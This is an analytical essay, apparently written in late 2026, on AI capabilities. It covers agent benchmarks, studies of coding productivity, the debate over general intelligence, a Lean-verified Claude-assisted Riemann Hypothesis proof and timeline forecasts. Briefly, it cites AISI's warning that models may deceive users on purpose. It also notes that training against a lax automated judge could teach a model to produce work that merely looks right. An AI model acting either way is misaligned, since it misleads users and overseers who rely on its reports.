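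Differences in the kind of work probably explain more of the gap. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results evaluators can inspect in a web viewer, so it contains a lot of design, animation and 3D modelling. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. At launch, the few projects that AI completed on the Remote Labor Index included report writing, interactive charts, image generation and some audio editing, which suit current models. An agent can check a report by rereading it, but to check an animation it has to watch the result and notice what looks wrong. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents' inability to check such work.

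Neither score therefore measures how much of the economy's work AI can do. GDPval overstates it by giving models clean, self-contained tasks, often in the formats they handle best. The Remote Labor Index probably understates it for office work, because so much of the index is multimedia work. The index also leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that involves a client or a team, so even a score of 100 per cent wouldn't show that AI could replace all remote workers.

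### Finished tasks and partial credit

One task in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, is an expense claim, which is closer to ordinary office work. The agent has to follow a PDF guide, find the receipts in an email account, match them with bank records and fill in an old-fashioned web form. A new email that changes the claim can arrive while the agent is working, and it can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user. The benchmark has 108 such tasks, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours.

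Each task has 27 checkpoints on average. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) explains that the binary score counts a task only if the agent gets full marks, while the partial score averages the marks over all the tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks and got a partial score of 54.8 per cent in the same run. The 72.6 per cent that OpenAI reported for Astra is a partial score, so it is comparable with Opus 4.8's 54.8 per cent. Comparing it with the binary score of 20.6 per cent would make Astra seem more than three times as good as Opus 4.8.

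We can't convert one kind of score into the other without knowing how the marks are distributed. If an agent completes a share *c* of the tasks and averages *m* on the rest, then

partial score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*m*

Opus 4.8 averaged about 43 per cent on the tasks it didn't finish (*m*). If Astra's average on its unfinished tasks was also 43 per cent, it completed about 52 per cent of all the tasks. If that average was 65 per cent, it completed only about 22 per cent, hardly more than Opus 4.8. Both would give a partial score of 72.6.

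The two scores can rank models differently. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that Qwen-CUA-Max completed 21.2 per cent of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, slightly more than Opus 4.8, but its partial score, 53.3 per cent, was slightly lower. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Claude Opus 5.5 passes 43.4 per cent of the tasks and Astra 42.6 per cent, but Astra has the higher average score, 73.1 per cent to 71.6. These differences are small enough to be noise.

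Partial credit is useful for tracking progress and for users willing to finish the job. For automation the binary score matters more, because an expense claim with one wrong amount may be sent back. Completion is also expensive. Opus 4.8's run cost about $72 per task, or about $350 per completed task, not counting the time needed to check which tasks were complete.

The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* usually failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check their work. They rarely failed because they couldn't operate the software. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on noticing and repairing mistakes. Unlike on the Remote Labor Index, task length affected success. None of the models in the length comparison completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. A long office task gives an agent more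 facts to keep track of, whereas a long animation may be mostly repetitive labour for a person.

### From code to products

A benchmark ends when the agent submits its work, but in a company somebody then has to review it, combine it with the rest of the company's work and persuade customers to use it. Software is the best place to study these later stages, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each step.

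In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked his engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year. He measured productivity by merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that have been reviewed and added to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3, but this took ten months.

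AI may not have caused all of that increase. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with that of co-workers in the same month. Their main estimate is a 46 per cent increase over the baseline. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The company is also an unusually favourable case, because it paid for the tools without limits and its staff were keen to experiment.

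The total number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with an automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but weaker evidence against slow damage, such as code that nobody at the company fully understands.

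A pull request still needs more work before it becomes a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from a year earlier and estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

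| Stage | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases, the versions that users can install, rose by only 30 per cent. If the software company followed the same pattern, its pull requests doubled but its output of finished products grew much less.

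Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks. Their model combines AI's output at one stage with human effort at the next, and the data fit an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25. This number describes how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other, and 0.25 means not at all easily. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output is

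*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is AI's output and *H* is human effort, both starting at 1. The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. Raising *A* to 2.8 with *H* unchanged raises *Y* to 1.24. Raising *A* without limit only gets *Y* to 1.26. Once code is plentiful, more of it is almost worthless unless people can review and release more of it, or AI takes over those stages too.

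Even the number of releases may overstate the benefit. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them, but the data aren't enough to tell which.

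*Who is using AI to code?*, an older study, estimated that AI wrote about 29 per cent of the Python functions produced in the United States but raised programmers' output by only 3.6 per cent. Experienced programmers got nearly all of the benefit. A study by He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers, which may reflect better tools or just a different group of programmers.

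### Missing abilities or slow organisations

Adoption among programmers is no longer slow. More than 70 per cent of developers use AI daily in 2026, according to a figure cited by He and colleagues. The effect on final output has been much slower to appear, and this has two main explanations.

One explanation is that AI still lacks abilities that jobs require. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, says current systems are limited in their reliability and their ability to learn on the job and cope with messy environments. If so, firms are right to hold back on using AI, and output will rise when the models improve.

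The other explanation is that the abilities exist but organisations haven't adapted to them. AISI also expects that systems able to automate most cognitive work could exist long before firms use them that way. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because laws, habits and procedures had to change first. If this is the main cause, low output is weak evidence of how capable AI is, and output could rise a great deal without better models.

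Surveys that ask firms whether they use AI, or whether it has raised profits, can't show whether AI is held back by missing abilities or by organisations that are slow to change, since both would lead to widespread use with modest profits. The Remote Labor Index is more informative because it tests AI agents on freelance projects, where there is no committee to persuade and no old procedure to replace. The agents had plenty of time and software, but Fable 5 still failed to produce acceptable work on 84 per cent of the projects in July, so it does lack abilities that this kind of work requires.

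In software the evidence is more mixed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones. The smaller increase was not statistically significant. The employer and the tools were the same in both cases, so a generally slow organisation can't explain the difference. The models may be less useful on old code, although the newer repositories also use more modern technology. But developers' gains kept growing for months after they adopted the tools, as one would expect if people need time to learn to use them.

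That growth isn't strong evidence for slow adaptation, because three major models came out during the study. He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of each release from the effect of practice. To check their method, they also tested a made-up release in August 2025, when no new model came out. The made-up release seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones, so the method couldn't separate the effect of better models from the general upward trend.

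A large company could run an experiment to test more reliably whether AI's missing abilities or the company's own organisation is holding back output. It could give randomly chosen teams a new model while the others kept the old one, and separately choose some teams at random to reorganise their reviewing and planning around AI. If output rose mainly in the teams with the new model, missing abilities were holding them back. If it rose mainly in the reorganised teams, the organisation was. If it rose only in the teams that got both, both were limiting output. The company should count releases and customers' use of them, because lines of code and pull requests can increase without a rise in either.

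A rougher test is to look at start-ups, which have no old procedures to protect. If new firms built around AI still need about as many people per product as established ones, slow organisations can't be the main problem. If they need far fewer, established firms are probably leaving a lot of AI's existing ability unused.

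## Whether uneven abilities count as general intelligence

The best current models do some work better than most professionals and fail at other work that an ordinary adult finds easy. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and linguist Leon Bergen argue that this unevenness is no reason to deny the models general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards".

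Chen and colleagues point out that we regard human beings as generally intelligent, even though nobody is perfect, nobody can do everything, and everybody is much better at some things than at others. They argue that general intelligence therefore can't require perfection, universality or an even spread of abilities, and that it would be unfair to demand these of a machine. They also don't require a machine to surpass people, as Johnson notes in an account for the University of California.

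Johnson also describes the positive evidence that Chen and colleagues sort into three tiers. The first, the level of the Turing test, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. In February, Chen and colleagues held that frontier models had reached the first two tiers. Few people ever reach the third, so a machine could miss it and still be as intelligent as humans.

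General intelligence doesn't require perfection, so one silly mistake doesn't prove that a model isn't intelligent. But this argument shows only that some gaps are acceptable, and others can still be serious enough to rule out general intelligence.

Most gaps in a person's abilities come from what they haven't learned. A physicist who speaks no Mandarin, for example, could learn it in a few years. A model that loses a user's corrections when the session ends has a different kind of gap, because it can't retain what it learns, as people do to fill their other gaps. Chen and colleagues could reply that a person with severe amnesia has the same problem, and we wouldn't call her unintelligent. That seems correct, but she still couldn't hold most jobs. She has general intelligence but doesn't match other people across most cognitive tasks.

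*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the article, objects that Chen and colleagues shift from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The shift matters because most definitions of AGI require a machine to match people across most or all cognitive tasks. Chen and colleagues make a good case that current models have general intelligence in the same sense as the woman with amnesia, but a much weaker case that they are AGI.

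*Nature* also published a letter in reply, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. One defense of this claim is that people and models aren't comparable, because our idea of intelligence comes from people, whereas engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting text. That difference is real, but knowing what a process rewards doesn't tell us which abilities it produces. Evolution, for example, rewarded reproduction and produced people who can do algebra.

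### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, nine months after the *Nature* article, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The result may belong in the superhuman tier.

The Riemann Hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers thin out. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a formula from Carl Friedrich Gauss predicts about 78,627, an error of 129 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). If the hypothesis is true, the error in the count of primes up to *x* never grows much faster than the square root of *x*.

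Formally, the hypothesis states that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, lie on the line in the complex plane with real part ½, apart from some trivial ones. A zero with real part 0.8 would cause errors that grow roughly like *x*^0.8. At a trillion, those errors would be in the billions, compared with about a million if they grew like the square root of *x*.

Alpöge's approach descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for a similar problem about curves, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains. To show that a curve has few points of a certain kind, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero at every one of them, and zero many times over. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats. If it vanishes *m* times at each of *N* points, then

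*N* × *m* ≤ *D*, so *N* ≤ *D*/*m*

With *D* = 1,000 and *m* = 10, there can be at most 100 points.

Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the proof as a tension between high divisibility and limited size. For example, a positive whole number that is divisible by 2 ten times over must be at least 1,024, so it is a contradiction if the number is also known to be smaller. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to vanishing ten times over, so Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with proposing the chain's length, which grows with the square root of the range of numbers under study.

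*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages:

1. The theta lifts and other tools put an upper limit on a weighted sum over the primes. Over long stretches, the limit grows only slightly faster than the square root.
2. A zero to the right of the critical line would eventually push the sum above that limit, so there are no such zeros.
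3. The zeros come in mirror pairs on either side of the line, so there are none to the left of it either.

The first stage contains nearly all the difficulty.

Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Claude then "far outpaced" him. He admitted in a footnote that he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them might make no sense. This is his own account, and he works for the company that makes Claude, but he had little to gain professionally from that admission.

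According to Anthropic, Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis earlier in the year, though it found another new result along the way. The later success may have come from a better model or from Alpöge's direction. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he used an internal version of Claude, so outsiders can't easily separate the two effects.

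The proof is a breakthrough of the kind that Chen and colleagues' third tier requires, although a person and a machine made it together. It is also evidence against the view that language models can only repeat what they have read. But it adds little to the case for generality, because models were already strong in mathematics. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares it to Move 37, the famous move by the program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Yates may not intend it, but the comparison also shows why one achievement is weak evidence of generality, since AlphaGo could only play Go. Claude models can do a great deal besides mathematics, but the claim of generality rests on that breadth, which they had before the proof.

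### What the computers checked

Alpöge released 175,187 files of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, instead of publishing a paper. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and the steps before it, so nobody has to trust Claude or read 17 million lines. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* addresses the concern that one computer is checking another's work. Claude's output is statistical, while the kernel applies fixed rules literally. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

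A proof could pass Lean's checks and still mislead if the theorem it proved weren't really the Riemann Hypothesis. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addressed this possibility. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted definition of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several checkers then accepted the proof, including two that are formally proven to reject false proofs.

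The communities certified that the statement and the proof are correct. Hindustan Times later wrongly reported that nobody outside Alpöge's team had confirmed the statement.

Someone could also cheat by adding an assumption that makes the theorem easy, but *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written checker accepted all 1,484,729 declarations behind them. Four of the five theorems extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, which govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The communities' certificate names only the classical hypothesis, but Rubinstein's checks cover all five theorems. Maier points out that even these don't cover the broader families of functions that people often include in the "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis".

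### What mathematicians still lack

Almost every mathematician already believed the Riemann Hypothesis and wanted to know why it was true. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify the proof, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that "we just don't know what the proof is". Many researchers had expected that a proof would require new theory. James Maynard of the University of Oxford thinks it is too early to tell whether this one contains new theory or uses existing techniques. His colleague Jonathan Keating sees "completely different ingredients" from those in OpenAI's October proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis. That earlier proof mostly combined familiar ideas.

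Alpöge first said that Claude's account in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length as 60,000 pages. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, cut the Lean code to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original.

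Readable versions are still incomplete. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen numbered statements and proves none of them outright. Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out one arithmetic bound. Two other accounts exceed a thousand pages each. Root.cz reports that AI did much of the work on them and that no independent mathematician has fully reviewed them. As of early December, no journal had published a complete account, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, hadn't decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

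We shouldn't conclude that Claude lacks understanding just because people don't yet understand its proof. A student may fail to follow a lecture because it is bad or because the subject is hard. But explaining an idea well is also a cognitive ability, and good mathematicians have it. Its 60,000-page explanation suggests that Claude had not worked out which parts of its argument mattered. The much shorter code five days later suggests that Claude could find many of the unnecessary parts when people asked. That makes the weakness look less fundamental.

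### The status of the Navier–Stokes problem

OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations is older and more contested. Scientific American reported in September that an internal OpenAI model had shown that the equations can "blow up", meaning they predict an infinite speed at some point in the fluid. OpenAI says Lean certified the proof. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denies this. Willison recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the two had been working with Claude and OpenAI's Codex for almost a year. If the allegation is true, the model's proof could still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence of original insight.

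On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid that starts calm can reach infinite speed with no outside force acting on it. Understanding AI calls this a stronger result than OpenAI's. It depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released when Hindustan Times described the paper, so other mathematicians couldn't yet check it fully. Understanding AI counts the problem as solved since September, while Hindustan Times still counts the Poincaré conjecture as the only one of the seven Clay prize problems to be solved. Whichever is right, the evidence for the Riemann proof is considerably stronger.

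### Driving, bodies and meaning

Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived after the Riemann proof. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He wrote that most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while machines with billions of hours of data still can't drive at level 5 (post reproduced in NDTV, 2026). Level 5 means driving anywhere, in any conditions a human driver could handle. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

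Musk's conclusion doesn't follow, since one proof can't show superiority in nearly all cognitive work. LeCun's comparison has weaknesses too, but his point about efficient learning holds. One critic answered that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, which is about 100,000 hours at 16 waking hours a day. Even if we count all of it, a billion hours of driving data is still 10,000 times as much. Another critic pointed out that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. This shows that a machine can do useful driving without reaching level 5, but those cars run specialised software. Nobody has shown that the model behind the Riemann proof could learn to drive in 20 hours, as a human-like general intelligence can.

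Defenders of AGI can reply that driving and household chores are physical skills, and that most definitions cover only cognitive ones. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, questions whether we can separate the two so neatly. Perhaps people understand "balance" or "fragile" partly because they have fallen over and broken things. If so, a definition that excludes physical skills also excludes part of cognition. Models' trouble with 3D design and animation fits this view. But people who have been unable to move their limbs since birth usually develop normal intelligence, so controlling a body can't be essential. Seeing, hearing and touching the world may matter more, and current models get some sight and sound from images and recordings.

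Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller made a more radical objection in 2020. They argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside language. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns to predict their messages so well that it can impersonate one of them. But when the other is facing a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never come across a stick.

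This argument combines a prediction with a claim about what meaning is. The prediction that such systems would fail on new practical problems looks weaker now that agents can repair software they have never seen. These agents also learn from more than text, because they act and observe the results. The claim about meaning is harder to test. The Riemann proof is barely relevant to it, because checking a proof in Lean only requires manipulating symbols, and Bender never denied that a machine could do that.

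### The limitations that researchers listed

AISI has a more practical list of what is missing. It mainly interviewed experts who think scaling up language models will be enough to reach AGI, so most of the obstacles on its list are ones that even optimists acknowledge. Its summary covers six, and the results of 2026 have weakened some much more than others.

**Original insight** has changed the most, at least in mathematics. Most interviewees considered its absence a major shortcoming, and AISI noted that agents writing scientific papers tended to recycle ideas or pursue uninteresting ones. In March the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (quoted by Understanding AI). If he was right, the proof contains at least one original idea, and Alpöge credits Claude with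 important ones. There is much less evidence of originality outside mathematics. For instance, METR's researchers found none of the models' proposals for new AI tests useful.

Models are also clearly getting better at long tasks. AISI cited a doubling time of seven months for the length of software task that models can complete, and the pace has been faster since 2024. Alpöge and Claude's project ran from early October to mid-November, but we can't count it as a six-week task for an AI because Alpöge was directing it.

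AI agents still struggle in **messy settings**, though less than they did. AISI cites Project Vend, in which Claude ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit. Agents have since improved at whole freelance projects and at office tasks where new information arrives midway, but they still fail at most of the freelance projects.

The evidence on reliability is less encouraging. At OpenAI, agents' success rates on research tasks rose a lot between March and October, but the length of task they complete 80 per cent of the time seems to have barely changed. AISI warns that false statements don't always mean a model lacks ability. Training may have rewarded the model for sounding confident, or the model may be deceiving its users on purpose. A developer could perhaps correct the first problem quickly by rewarding models for admitting uncertainty, but deception would be harder to detect and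 more worrying.

**Adaptability** means learning on the job. A new employee finds out in her first month which customers are difficult, and she still knows it a year later. A language model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, normally stay fixed once it is in use. It can take in new facts through its context window, the text it can process at one time, but it loses them when that text is gone unless some software saves them. Some of AISI's interviewees think that AGI is impossible without continual learning, in which a model keeps improving through experience after its release.

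One way to get closer to this is to give the model notes, summaries and a searchable record of past work. This already helps a great deal within a session, as the scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The other way is to update the model's weights. AISI mentions research on models that adapt their own weights and suggests watching whether it moves from laboratory demonstrations into real use. Updating weights is risky because new training can damage old skills, and a model that learns from its users can also learn their mistakes. The results of 2026 have therefore reduced this limitation for work that takes a day, but not for work that takes a year.

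The remaining limitation is work that is hard to verify, and the evidence for it conflicts. Experts often prefer a model's reports and spreadsheets to a professional's, even though computers can't grade such work. But models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

### Why success in mathematics may not transfer

The obvious reason is that developers can most easily train models on work that a computer can check. AISI adds that even when the results of a strategic decision finally appear, they are hard to trace back to that decision.

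A checker also helps after training. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only one attempt out of a hundred. If it makes 500 independent attempts and Lean checks them all, the chance of getting at least one correct proof is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

A model that is wrong 99 per cent of the time thus becomes part of a system that almost always delivers a correct proof. If Lean were replaced by a judge who accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in a hundred, an accepted answer would be right only about half the time. On average, 500 attempts produce five correct answers and 495 wrong ones, and the judge would accept all five correct answers and about five of the wrong ones. If the judge accepted one wrong answer in ten, an accepted answer would be right about 9 per cent of the time.

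Real automated judges can be at least this bad. When the Center for AI Safety's automated judge marked GPT-5.5's freelance projects, human evaluators rejected at least 64 per cent of those it passed. Training a model to score well with such a judge could make this problem worse, because the model would learn to produce work that looks right.

In other fields, good checks exist but are slow. A clinical trial can show whether a drug works, but nobody can run 500 in an afternoon. Hindustan Times makes the related point that in medicine and materials science, no software can certify an answer that nobody can explain.

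Skills learned in one field could still plausibly transfer to others. A model that learns to plan, notice contradictions and abandon a bad approach in mathematics might do the same when it drafts a contract. Many jobs also contain parts that a computer can check. Understanding AI suggests that we could end up with models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Software can easily check a wedding's budget, the seating capacity and the caterer's availability, but not whether two cousins who haven't spoken for years should share a table.

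A developer could measure how much skill in mathematics and code transfers to other work by training a copy of a model further on those two subjects alone. Experts could then compare its essays, strategies and research proposals with the original model's, without knowing which model wrote which. If the further training improved this work, success on tasks with checkable answers would be a better guide to general ability than it is now.

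The Riemann project is slight evidence against full transfer. Alpöge and Claude could use Lean to check whether a finished proof was valid, but not to judge whether a half-formed idea was worth weeks of work. Alpöge says he made that judgement. Claude may have been able to make it too, so the next major proof will be more informative if nobody tells the model which ideas to pursue.

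## Turning a gap into a date

To turn a gap into a date, we need a rate of change and a reason to think it will last. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, has grown exponentially. The time left therefore depends on how many more times it has to double:

time left = doubling time × log₂(target / current level)

Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent time horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings away. Reaching it would take 301 days if the horizon doubles every 89 days, 13.5 months if it doubles every four months, and almost two years if it doubles every seven months.

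The table starts from 16 hours on 1 April 2026, but an employer who wants the job done properly 80 per cent of the time has to start from a lower figure. For the earlier models METR tested, the 80 per cent horizon was about a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon, which adds 2.3 doublings to the number needed. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was an eleventh, which adds 3.5.

| Doubling time | One month of work at 50% | At 80%, if that horizon is 5 times shorter | At 80%, if it is 11 times shorter |
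|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | February 2028 | July 2028 |
| 7 months | March 2028 | July 2029 | March 2030 |

The dates span more than three years, although they all concern the same model and target. The stricter standard also delays the date more when progress is slow. With the fivefold gap, it adds seven months in the top row and sixteen in the bottom row.

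Newer data support the middle row. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double every 3.6 months. At that pace, a horizon of 40 hours in September would reach a working month in April 2027.

All of these dates assume that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR didn't try to fit an S-shaped curve, because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and tiny differences in the data can put the ceiling almost anywhere. We therefore can't predict from the past trend when growth will stop. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing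 spending. The reasoning is plausible, since a company can't keep multiplying one part of its budget once it is already large, but the slowdown hadn't appeared by November.

The dates also apply only to METR's tidy software tasks. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the 50 per cent horizon was a little over two hours in October, and doubling every five months would bring it to a working month in mid-2029. The 80 per cent horizon has grown so slowly that it would not reach a working month until the early 2040s. Each projection rests on two data points, so neither date is very reliable. But there is also some data to support the view that AI is far from doing a month of ordinary work.

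### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more than software. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that it combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale. Few models have taken all of these tests, and the best models soon get nearly full marks on the older ones. The index gets around this by using models that took several tests to work out how hard each test is relative to the others. Its basic formula is

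expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, which is its ECI, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model is expected to score 50 per cent when the two are equal. The slope, *α*, determines how quickly scores rise as capability grows. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI-1 has a slope of 0.21, so going from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 13 points of ECI. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08 and takes about 35.

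Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from the published scores. In November 2026 it switched to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Claude Fable 5, for example, scores 162.5, with a range from 159 to 166.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. An earlier Epoch analysis put the rate at about 15 points a year from April 2024, up from about 8 before then. Astra's score of 167 implies a rise of nearly 16 points a year since GPT-5. At 15 points a year, the best models would go from 20 to 80 per cent in under a year on a benchmark like ARC-AGI-1, but would take more than two years on one like WeirdML.

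No ECI score marks human level. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, without reference to human performance. It calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number".

Giving people the same tests wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose someone scores 95 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 20 per cent on WeirdML because she has little experience of programming. The formula puts her at 159 on the first test and 128 on the second. The difference is about two years of AI progress, so no single number describes her well. Even the two models that topped the index in November fell short of Hong's standard for Epoch employees. We can estimate that the best score will reach 180 around the middle of 2027, but we can't say how such a model's abilities would compare with a person's.

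### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, progress will accelerate, and projections that assume a constant rate will give dates that are too late. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, proposed using this kind of index to detect such an acceleration.

METR has since looked for an acceleration inside Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 interviewing researchers and examining data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate from Anthropic's version of the ECI is 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026),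 METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

This is the best evidence so far that the loop has started, but outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the acceleration fell to 1.4 times when METR included every developer's models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Epoch's steady trend doesn't contradict METR, since much of the acceleration appears only in unreleased models.

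Anthropic publishes a more direct measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. This rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate this, which is a reason for caution. Extrapolating the trend is also unreliable. If we take the February share as 1 per cent, a straight line reaches 100 per cent in early 2028, while an S-shaped curve passes 90 per cent in February 2027. The choice of curve shifts the date by a year, and two data points are too few to establish which curve is right.

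OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. If that was still true in October, when the success rate was 35 per cent, agents completed fewer than one in five of these tasks alone. "Intern" therefore seems a fair description if it implies needing a lot of help. OpenAI next aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

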